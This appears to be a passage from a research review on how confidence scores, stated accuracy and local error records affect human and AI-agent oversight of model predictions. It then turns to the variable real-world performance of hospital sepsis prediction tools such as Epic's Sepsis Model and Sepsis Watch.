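A much larger experiment seems to point the other way. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, asked 1,224 people on Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk to predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. For each of 40 dates, participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction with its confidence, and could then change their answer. They also saw the model's stated accuracy on earlier data, which was 60% for some participants and 90% for others. After the first 20 dates, they learned how often the model had been right on those dates (55% or 95%).

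These are the effects on the first 20 dates, for the people whose model was right 55% of the time:

| Measure | High instead of low confidence | Stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the predictions were right | +7.2% | +2.7% |
| Final answers that agreed with the model | no reliable effect | +2.9% |
| Switching to the model's answer after disagreeing | no reliable effect | +5.5% |
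| Self-reported trust | no effect | +7.7% |

Confidence and stated accuracy were closer in their influence on behaviour than the table suggests. In Rechkemmer and Yin's supplementary analysis, confidence explained 0.5% of the variation in switching and stated accuracy explained 0.8%. Accuracy and confidence differed more clearly after people learned how the model had done on the first 20 dates. This observed accuracy had more effect than confidence on every measure except belief.

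This does not contradict the flight simulator result, because the two experiments varied confidence differently. Each person in the dating experiment saw only high confidence (80% to 100%) or only low confidence (50% to 80%). Confidence was therefore just another overall figure when the groups were compared, and the comparison can't show whether people used it to separate good predictions from bad ones. Confidence was also only weakly related to whether the prediction was right for three of the four models.

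A report that influences trust more is also not necessarily more useful. People who saw 60% and people who saw 90% received identical predictions, so the difference in their behaviour had no basis in the model's reliability. In the last 20 dates, every group again saw the same predictions, and 16 of them were right. The accuracy people had just learned was therefore 25 points too low for half of them and 15 points too high for the rest. That accuracy came from only 20 cases, and 11 right out of 20 is compatible with any underlying accuracy from about 32% to 77%. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that relying so heavily on such a short record may be irrational.

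Overall accuracy doesn't always influence people, either. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) varied the stated accuracy in an earlier experiment with the same dating task. According to *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), people who saw no accuracy figure switched to the model's answer in about 30% of disagreements. A stated accuracy of 60% or 70% did not change that rate, but 90% or 95% raised it. The effect disappeared once people learned how accurate the model had been on their own cases.

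He and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 281 people judged ten loan applications with advice that was right on seven of them. People who saw only the advice were right 54% of the time, and those who also learned that the system was 75% accurate were right 55% of the time. A third group also read an analogy comparing the system's accuracy to the accuracy of a weather forecast, the effectiveness of a vaccine or the punctuality of French trains, and they were right only 48% of the time. He and colleagues suspect that participants overestimated their own skill. People who believe they are more accurate than the system have no reason to follow its advice.

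When people get no performance figures, they seem to estimate a model's reliability themselves. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people relied more on a model if it agreed with them in cases where they felt confident. Judging a model this way counts against it whenever it correctly disagrees with a person who is confident but wrong.

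### Percentages and frequencies

The format of a confidence figure may matter as much as its accuracy. Cao and colleagues asked 50 people with no training in skin cancer diagnosis (average age 26) to judge 15 photographs of skin marks, three of which showed melanoma. For each photograph, participants chose "benign" or "cancer", saw the classifier's verdict and then gave a final answer. They received no feedback. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays: the verdict alone, or the verdict with raw confidence as a percentage, recalibrated confidence as a percentage, or recalibrated confidence as a frequency.

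Participants initially disagreed with the classifier in 375 of 750 judgments. If they understood the confidence figure, they should have switched to the classifier's verdict more often when its confidence was high. The χ² statistic in the table measures how strongly switching was related to the classifier's raw confidence. A value above 3.8 would occur less than 5% of the time if the two were unrelated.

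| Display | Disagreements | χ² | Switched when the classifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 76 | 0.25 | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | 91 | 0.00 | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Recalibrated percentage | 105 | 0.07 | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Recalibrated frequency | 103 | 26.05 | 12 of 21 (57%) |

Only the frequency display led people to switch their answers more often when the classifier was more confident. No display reduced over-reliance, and the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. People were right 53% of the time before they saw the classifier's verdict and 67% of the time after, but the classifier alone was right on 80% of the images.

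The over-reliance result depends on just three images, the only ones the classifier got wrong. It called one melanoma benign with a raw confidence of 94%, although 86% of participants had initially recognised it as cancer. Someone who used the confidence figure as intended would have been more likely to call it benign too. The frequency result is more convincing, since all four groups saw the same images, but each group had only about a dozen people.

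The frequency display was also oddly worded. For an image with a recalibrated confidence of 72%, participants read that in 100 similar samples the "AI would predict 72 to be benign", and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. The researchers got the second number by applying the 72% twice (100 × 0.72 = 72, and 72 × 0.72 = 51.8). But a classifier that gives an image a 72% chance of being benign will label it benign, so it would label all 100 such images benign and be right about 72 times.

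A reader could easily conclude from the sentence that the verdict was close to a coin toss. The wording also exaggerates the difference between weak and strong verdicts. A confidence of 60% becomes "60" and "36", while 95% becomes "95" and "90", so the second number rises by 54 points when the confidence rises by 35. Participants may have responded to this wider spread, to the extra number or to the frequency format. Cao and colleagues did not test a plain statement such as "72 of 100 images like this are benign", which would have helped to separate these explanations.

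The researchers calculated the display's numbers from a confidence score that they had recalibrated on images from a public dataset. The display sounds like a track record, but nobody had counted 100 similar images where the participants worked. The result is therefore some evidence for presenting confidence as a frequency, but it doesn't show how people respond to a log of local cases.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested a simpler sentence, which stated that the model's prediction was "correct N times out of 10" for similar individuals. This was also a restated confidence score, but the researchers had checked that it matched the model's actual accuracy. In their experiment, 72 people used details from the 1994 US census to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants who saw the sentence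 followed the model more often when its confidence was high, while those who didn't see it followed the model about equally often at every confidence level. All the confidence figures were given as frequencies, so the experiment can't show whether percentages would have worked as well.

### Why well-placed trust may not improve decisions

Zhang and colleagues also expected people's decisions to become more accurate, but accuracy did not improve. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the model. They were less accurate than the model at every level of its confidence, so even when its confidence was low, their own answers were not a better alternative.

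A fictional example shows when confidence can help. An AI system is confident about half of a hospital's images and doubtful about the other half, and two doctors review its readings:

| Share of images read correctly | AI confident | AI doubtful | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Doctor A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Doctor B | 90% | 50% | 70% |

Always following the AI system, as the overall figures suggest both doctors should, would make them right 75% of the time. If Doctor A instead follows it only when it is confident, she or he will be right on 95% of that half of the images and 70% of the other half, or 82.5% overall. Doctor B finds the same images hard as the system does, so ignoring its doubtful readings would lower Doctor B's accuracy to 72.5%. Case-by-case confidence can therefore raise Doctor A's accuracy by 7.5 points but doesn't help Doctor B, though it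 is equally accurate for both.

Experiments that use a system much more accurate than its users can also be misleading, because any display that makes people follow the system more will raise their accuracy, even if they follow its wrong advice more too. Zhang and colleagues raise this concern about an earlier study of deception detection, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and others in which people did better with models that stated more confidence than their accuracy justified. The same problem may explain that result.

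### Inaccurate confidence

When people and the system are more evenly matched, inaccurate confidence does harm. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify the cities in photographs, choosing from three options. The AI system was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence differed between groups:

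| Average confidence | Share of advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

An error of 10 points in the system's stated confidence, in either direction, removed around two-fifths of the benefit. Only 26% of people with the overconfident system recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident system recognised that it was underconfident.

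In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the system was overconfident or underconfident, gave them feedback on each practice case and summarised the system's performance. About three-quarters of participants with a miscalibrated system recognised the problem. But they came to distrust the system's answers and rejected more good advice, so their results did not improve significantly.

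Participants who learned about the system's overconfidence trusted it less in general, although people who know how much a system overstates its confidence could in principle subtract that amount. A site can avoid this problem by using its track record to correct the figure before anyone sees it. In the first experiment, people gained nearly 5 points more from a system that stated 70% than from one that stated 80%, which suggests how much the correction could help.

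Showing raw confidence can be worse than showing none. *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, by Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, reports an experiment in which 135 people named the objects in distorted photographs with help from one of three classifiers. Some saw only the classifier's best guess, and others saw all its options in shades of green that represented its confidence. The confidence display raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier. With the worst one, which was less accurate than people, it lowered the odds by 23% and made people switch their answers more often. That classifier was also the most poorly calibrated, so it isn't clear whether its low accuracy or its poor calibration was responsible. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, 130 people monitored a model that sorted images,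 and they performed better when its confidence tracked its accuracy than when it was always highly confident.

Nizri and colleagues, however, found no benefit from calibration alone. They asked 150 people how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity after seeing a forecast of rain, and 175 people how likely they were to approve a loan after seeing a forecast of repayment. Recalibration cut the average calibration error from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8 for rain, and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. People's choices correlated with the forecasts about as strongly as before, and their trust in the model did not change significantly.

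Correlation is a poor test of calibration, though. Like AUROC, it stays the same if a forecaster adds ten points to every probability and people's decisions don't change. Nizri and colleagues found that recalibration did not make people follow the forecasts more closely, but this result doesn't show whether people cancelled the right activities or approved the right loans.

They did raise the correlation with a different correction, based on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. In this theory, people act as if a stated probability p were

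w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is a number estimated from experiments. With the value for Americans that the researchers used, 0.71, people treat a stated 90% roughly like 79% and a stated 10% roughly like 17%. The correction works backwards from this, so that when the true chance is 79%, the system states about 90%.

An overseer should be wary of this correction even if it makes people respond more strongly to the forecasts. It deliberately undoes the calibration, so a hospital that checked its log would find that cases given 90% turned out as predicted only 79% of the time. It also relies on a population average, so it would mislead doctors who already take percentages at face value.

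### Error rates for particular kinds of case

Overseers could also receive a track record sorted by type of case. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, one group worked alone, one saw an AI system's answers, and one saw the answers plus warnings about the system's weak spots.

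Each participant judged 30 items. The researchers simulated the AI system's answers so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, on 2 of 5 in one weak group and on 1 of 5 in another. In the fake-review task, for example, the weak groups were reviews under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. The warnings gave the system's error rate or accuracy for the group, such as "20% accurate for this type of instance". The researchers told everyone who had the system's help that it was 90% accurate, although it was right on 22 of the 30 items, or 73%.

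People who had the system with warnings were significantly more accurate than people working alone on the reviews (by 6 to 22 points) and on the birds (by 0 to 16 points). They were not significantly more accurate overall than people who had the system without warnings on either task, so these gains don't show that the warnings added anything to the AI system's help. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the warnings. On satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time, there were no significant differences between the groups.

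The warnings clearly helped in one of the six weak groups, a pair of similar woodpecker species. People working alone could tell the two apart fairly well. Those who had the system without warnings followed its mistakes and did worse, while those with warnings did about as well as people working alone. The warnings helped because people could identify the birds themselves once they stopped trusting the system's wrong answers.

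The review task shows that people can fail to use an error rate. Each review was either truthful or fake, so when the system was right 20% of the time, participants could have been right 80% of the time by always choosing the opposite answer. Yet the warnings produced no significant improvement in either group of reviews where the system did poorly. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants did not know whether to override the system even when they knew it was probably wrong. A message such as "choose the opposite answer" might have worked better than the figure alone.

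Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, came closer to giving such instructions. They used past results for both people and an AI system to find situations in which people wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the system. A language model described these situations in phrases such as "highway during the night", and participants learned in a training session when to ignore the system. The training improved accuracy by 5.2% when people looked for traffic lights in noisy photographs taken from cars. It had no effect when people answered exam questions, and showing them the recommendations without the training made their results on those questions worse.

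Both experiments fit the example of the two doctors. An error rate for a type of case is most useful when the overseer also knows how often people get such cases right. A hospital that records only the AI system's errors lacks the figure for people.

### What people say they prefer

Van der Waa and colleagues asked 40 people how they would want an imaginary self-driving car to present its advice to turn on automatic mode. The survey was part of their work on the Interpretable Confidence Measure, which computes confidence from similar past cases. Participants ranked five options. They preferred a general summary of past experience to a summary that added a specific occasion when the advice had been wrong, to a forecast of conditions ahead, and to no explanation. They ranked a description of the present situation about as highly as the general summary.

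The survey measured preferences rather than performance, and the two can conflict. Participants thought it mattered little to hear about past failures. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest this may reflect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. But an overseer needs to know about past failures to judge when the system might fail again.

The same researchers interviewed operators of ships that hold their position automatically. The operators understood the measure based on past cases best, but at first they preferred a neural network's own confidence score. They thought confidence was difficult to judge in their work and expected a good measure to be complex. When they saw examples from realistic situations, they tended to prefer explanations that referred to past cases. Even professionals may therefore ask for a report they understand less well,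 especially if they haven't seen how each one would look in use.

### When the overseer is an AI agent

AI agents increasingly receive the output of specialised models and decide what to do with it. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in this role. A separate classifier checked chest X-rays from 500 cases for eight findings, such as fluid around the lungs. For each finding, the agent either accepted the classifier's answer or escalated it, for example by asking a radiologist for a second reading.

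The researchers estimated the classifier's uncertainty by running it 30 times on each image with random parts of the network switched off. Answers that vary a lot between runs are less dependable. They gave the agent this information either as raw numbers with a note of the usual range, or as a flag that marked each finding "elevated risk" or "normal".

The agent escalated 63% of the classifier's errors when it saw the raw numbers and 79% when it saw the flag. On the half of the findings where the classifier was less certain, the share of wrong answers that the agent accepted fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. A flag based only on the classifier's ordinary confidence, without the repeated runs, also worked better than the raw scores.

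Hauke and colleagues conclude that the agent had the necessary information in both cases but could not interpret the raw numbers well. However, the researchers created the flag by fitting a statistical model to the classifier's errors on earlier images, a record that the agent with the raw numbers did not have. That agent could tell whether an uncertainty value was unusually high, but not how often findings with that value had been wrong, so the gain came from some mixture of a simpler format and a track record. Giving the agent a probability of error based on the same record would have helped to separate the two effects.

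But the agent also escalated more of the less certain findings with the flag (84%) than with the raw numbers (66%). If both sets of percentages refer to all of these findings, each additional wrong answer avoided took about three additional escalations. The flag also builds in a trade-off, because the researchers set its threshold to maximise the share of errors flagged plus the share of correct answers left unflagged. A hospital with few radiologists might prefer a higher threshold, but an overseer who receives only "elevated risk" or "normal" can't adjust it.

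The experiment used one agent, one classifier and images from one institution, and stronger agents may handle raw numbers better. It also did not test whether doctors would benefit from the same flag.

### Comparisons that are still missing

Apart from McGuirl and Sarter's pilots and the agent, the experiments that measured performance tested lay people. Professionals may know better how often they are right themselves, which matters when deciding whether to follow an AI system. They also face consequences for their mistakes and may use the same system for years, long enough to form their own view of its weaknesses. Results from lay people, such as the one from 20 speed dates, may therefore not apply to professionals.

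None of these studies gave people a real site's record of errors. The stated accuracy came from test data, a short practice session or the researchers' design, and Cabrera and colleagues' error rates described simulated answers. Real records would add difficulties such as few cases, missing outcomes and disagreement about what counts as an error.

None of the studies directly compared a local error rate with recalibrated confidence either. An experiment in the fictional hospital could do so by randomly assigning doctors to four groups. One group would see that 18 of the last 200 alarms were wrong, another would see that alarms with this stated confidence were right 41 times out of 52, a third would see both figures, and the fourth would see neither. Each group would need about 2,600 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in correct decisions from 80% to 83%, and more if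 decisions by the same doctor tend to be right or wrong together.

Over-reliance is even harder to measure, because it can occur only when the system is wrong. At the hospital's error rate of 9%, 2,600 alarms would include about 234 false ones. That would be enough to detect a fall in over-reliance from 50% to about 37%, but not a much smaller one. Cao and colleagues had 18 to 24 cases for each display in which the system was wrong.

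## How clinical prediction tools perform from hospital to hospital

Several American health systems have published records of how often their sepsis alarms were wrong. None of the experiments on overseers used a real site's error record. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Early treatment saves lives, but staff often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing. Many hospitals therefore use software that reads each patient's electronic record, updates a risk score every 15 or 20 minutes and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

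### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record software, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, then tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations there and measured an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alarm in 6,971 of the hospitalisations, or 18%. Of these, 843 involved sepsis, which gives a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed the other 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

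Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of federal health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that a definition based on billing codes alone was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

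Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much a model's measured performance depends on timing. They evaluated the same model on the same 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations three ways, each using the patient's highest score up to a different cutoff time. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model flagged.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
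|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Scores before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the definition. The model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so part of its apparent skill came from what clinicians had already noticed. Without that help, it did slightly worse than chance. (Scores from early in a stay also rest on less information, which may explain part of the fall.)

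A later study compared the model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. These factors tend to occur together, and nine hospitals are too few to show which matters most.

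Other hospitals have had results similar to Michigan's. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review by researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital network, covering 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools at 34 sites. The sepsis model averaged an AUROC of 0.65, and the tools' averages were consistently lower than Epic's own figures. Epic replied that most of the studies tested first-generation models and that its current sepsis model can adapt to each site.

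### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released that model, version 2, in 2022. Each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that by August 2025 it was running in 95 organisations with 731 hospitals, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. They tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had retrained it locally. Because each system could choose its own alarm threshold, the researchers compared them at the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

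| Health system | Encounters | With sepsis | AUROC | Score needed for an alarm | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare (Georgia) | 54,420 | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 103,818 | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

In Epic's own tests at three sites, AUROCs had ranged from 0.83 to 0.86. Only one of these four systems fell within that range, while two did better and one did slightly worse, so local performance can be better or worse than a vendor's figure.

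AUROC also poorly predicts what share of alarms are correct. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. With Oregon's sepsis rate and the same sensitivity and specificity, MetroHealth would have had about half of its alarms correct instead of a fifth.

The same score means something different at each site. A score of 30 would set off an alarm at Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. The score runs from 0 to 100 but isn't a probability. A doctor who moved from Emory to Michigan would have to relearn what a score of 30 implies, and could do so only from patient outcomes at Michigan.

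The 60% figure leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of care if no blood count is available yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Counting them as missed would lower the share of sepsis caught from 60% to 42% at Michigan and to 54% at Emory.

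Wong and colleagues suggest that the model works better on sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital. At Emory and MetroHealth, most cases began in the emergency department, while at Michigan and Oregon most began later. Michigan and Oregon also contributed only large specialist hospitals, which treat more complicated patients. These results fit the nine-hospital study of the model's first version.

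### A tool whose ranking held up elsewhere

Sepsis Watch, which researchers at Duke University in North Carolina developed on patients from 2014 and 2015, is the main counterexample. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments in Ohio. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at all four. At Duke it had been 0.88 on patients held back from the original data and 0.94 on later ones, according to *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, an earlier version of the paper, which also gives these results for each department:

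| Emergency department | AUROC | Sensitivity when 20% of alarms are correct | Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 0.919 | 76% | 24% |
| Barberton | 0.906 | 71% | 23% |
| Wadsworth | 0.928 | 61% | 20% |
| Green | 0.960 | 27% | 16% |

Green had the best AUROC and the worst results on the other two measures, probably because sepsis was rarer there. If every department required 20% of its alarms to be correct, Akron City would catch three-quarters of its sepsis cases and Green about a quarter. If Green accepted 16% instead, it would catch more than twice as many of its cases. Green's staff could not have learned this from a stable AUROC or from Akron City's figures.

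The four emergency departments also belong to the same health system, Summa Health, so they probably keep records and treat patients in similar ways. Sepsis models tend to do best in emergency departments. The study is good evidence that a model can still rank patients well in another state several years later, but weaker evidence about hospitals with different practices or patients on the wards.

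### One hospital, several error rates

A hospital that wants to report its own error rate must first decide what counts as sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 at nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, without showing the scores to clinicians. They graded the same scores against three standard definitions:

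- Sepsis-3, common in research, requires suspected infection (shown by cultures and antibiotics) and organ dysfunction. Dutta and colleagues had trained the model on this definition.
- SEP-1, the basis for US hospital quality reporting, requires signs of inflammation, such as an abnormal temperature or heart rate, and organ dysfunction.
- The Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance, requires sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction.

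| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 | 6.8% |
| ASE | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 | 5.9% |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. The last column uses a threshold that balances sensitivity and specificity. The model did best on SEP-1 by AUROC but on Sepsis-3 by AUPRC and positive predictive value, so a hospital could truthfully report either as the model's best result. Much of this difference comes from how common each outcome is. A model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the share of patients with the outcome. This model's AUPRC was about 8 times that share for Sepsis-3, 13 times for SEP-1 and 6 times for ASE.

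The alarm threshold changes the figures even more. Under the Sepsis-3 definition at Mass General Brigham, an alarm at a score of 9 caught 82% of cases, and 11% of the alarms were correct. Raising the threshold until the alarms caught only 60% of cases increased the share of correct alarms to 20%. That share never exceeded 50%, even at scores that few patients reached, so a doctor who read a score of 90 as a 90% risk would greatly overestimate the risk.

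Valan and colleagues give a more extreme example from Akron City. At a low threshold, Sepsis Watch would raise 147 alarms a day, 2% of them correct, an average of 7.1 hours before sepsis. At a higher threshold, it would raise 29 alarms a day, 20% of them correct, an average of 4.2 hours before sepsis. The higher threshold raises the positive predictive value almost tenfold without any change to the model, but staff lose about three hours of warning.

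The third choice is what to count. Suppose a patient's score is above the threshold at ten separate checks over two days, three of them in the eight hours before sepsis begins. If the hospital counts patients, this is one correct alarm. If it counts scores and asks whether sepsis followed within eight hours, three were correct and seven were false. Wong and colleagues made both kinds of count. These are their results for Emory, with the same alarm threshold throughout:

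| What counts as a correct alarm | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| The patient had an alarm at some point before sepsis | 0.90 | 25% |
| Sepsis followed this score at some point in the stay | 0.76 | 14% |
| Sepsis followed this score within 12 hours | 0.84 | 5% |
| Sepsis followed this score within 4 hours | 0.86 | 4% |

Across the three analyses that count individual scores, AUROC rises and positive predictive value falls as the time limit gets shorter. The model is better at identifying patients who are close to sepsis, but few patients develop it in any four-hour period.

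Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 of the model, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. When they evaluated it by patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and the positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alarms for each correct one. When they evaluated it by individual score, with an eight-hour limit, the AUROC was 0.62 and the positive predictive value was 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct one.

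They argue that counting patients makes the model look better than it is, because the method treats patients with and without sepsis differently. For patients who developed sepsis, the researchers used the highest score from the eight hours before it began, so earlier false alarms were not counted. For the rest, they used the highest score from the whole stay. Patients without sepsis also had a median stay of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with it, so the model had little time to raise false alarms for them.

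The AUROC of 0.62 needs some caution, because Dutta and colleagues also counted individual scores with an eight-hour limit and got 0.84. Local retraining may explain part of the difference. The method probably matters too, because Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each hour after admission and then averaged them. Their figure therefore excludes any accuracy the model gains from sepsis being more likely soon after arrival than days later. That is fair if doctors already know this, but it makes the test harder than the one Dutta and colleagues used.

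Hospitals often mute a patient's alarms for some hours after one goes off, to reduce interruptions for staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often have early false alarms, and the mute that follows can silence the correct one. The AUROC therefore depends on a setting the hospital chooses, and the vendor could not have measured it in advance.

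Whether to count by alarm or by patient depends on who will use the figure. A nurse responding to an alarm needs to know how often sepsis follows such an alarm within a few hours. A manager estimating how many patients a sepsis team will have to visit needs the count by patient. Either figure can mislead the other person. At Emory, a nurse given the per-patient figure would expect one alarm in four to be correct, when the actual rate is one in 25.

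### When an alarm changes the outcome

When an alarm leads to treatment that prevents the predicted illness, the alarm counts as incorrect. Suppose a hospital has alarms for 100 patients, 25 of whom would meet the definition of sepsis if nobody acted. If the alarms prompt early antibiotics that keep ten of those 25 from becoming that ill, only 15 alarms count as correct, and the positive predictive value falls from 25% to 15%.

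The record can also make the model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis-3 counts cultures and antibiotics as evidence of infection. If the 100 alarms lead doctors to order both for 15 other patients whose organs are failing for reasons other than infection, those alarms also count as correct. The positive predictive value then rises from 25% to 40%, although none of those 15 patients has sepsis. If both effects occur, they may partly cancel out, and the hospital can't tell from the total how large either one is.

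Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the second effect may have inflated their results, because clinicians saw version 2's alarms throughout the study. They give two reasons to think the inflation was small: sepsis was about as common as before version 2 arrived, and the four systems had already been using version 1's alarms. The first reason is weaker than it seems, because the overall rate can stay the same while different patients receive the cultures and antibiotics that define a case.

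The same problem affects the comparison between the two versions. Version 2 did better than version 1 at all four systems, where version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But by then version 1 was running silently and only version 2 was raising alarms. Any extra cultures and antibiotics would have gone to patients version 2 had flagged, which would favour version 2.

Silent tests avoid this problem because nobody acts on the scores. Those at Mass General Brigham and Tufts gave patient-level AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.86, within the range that Wong and colleagues found. The hospitals differ, so this is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that clinicians' responses didn't produce most of version 2's apparent performance.

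Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test by Kamran and colleagues, which excluded scores recorded after staff had begun to act. Excluding scores that followed orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics made little difference to version 2. Excluding those that followed the first lactate test lowered the AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75, though the AUPRC rose to 0.38. Wong and colleagues found only small falls for all of these orders. Version 2 therefore seems to depend much less than version 1 on what clinicians have already noticed, but the lactate result makes it somewhat uncertain how much less.

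Once a hospital turns the alarms on, it can no longer compare the model's predictions with outcomes that the alarms did not affect. Wong and colleagues could not test both versions silently because the hospitals relied on the alarms for care. A hospital could silence a small random share of alarms and compare the outcomes, but that would be hard to justify for a treatable emergency. It can at least keep its records from the silent trial and after launch separate, and check whether more patients receive cultures and antibiotics once the alarms are on.

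Outcomes altered by a tool's use can also distort its retraining. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, on the use of Sepsis Watch at Duke, warns of feedback loops when the tool prompts action for patients who would not have developed sepsis. A model retrained on these patients' records may learn to predict its own earlier alarms.

A tool's error rate also doesn't show whether it helps patients. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compared about 600,000 visits to two children's emergency departments from before and after the model's alarm was introduced. The model predicted sepsis less well than the vendor had reported, but once the alarm was in use, children with sepsis received their first dose of fluids about 17 minutes sooner. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6% to 4%,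 which could easily be chance, and other changes over those three years may explain some of the improvement.

An earlier study of the first Epic model found 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis after an alarm was introduced. Dutta and colleagues point out that comparisons of this kind have a further weakness, because alarms make staff look harder for sepsis and find milder cases. The death rate among recognised cases can therefore fall even if the same number of patients die.

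### How performance drifts

A local record may be out of date, because the patients, the staff's habits and the software may have changed since it was made. There is little evidence on how quickly sepsis models deteriorate. Dutta and colleagues calculated version 2's weekly AUROC and AUPRC from March to August 2024 and detected no decline, but less than six months is a short time to look for one. Nobody saw the scores during that test, so it could not detect changes caused by the alarms.

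Sepsis Watch was trained on patients at Duke and still worked well on patients treated in Ohio at least four years later, during the COVID-19 pandemic. But this is a comparison across both place and time, and it doesn't show how performance changed from month to month in either place.

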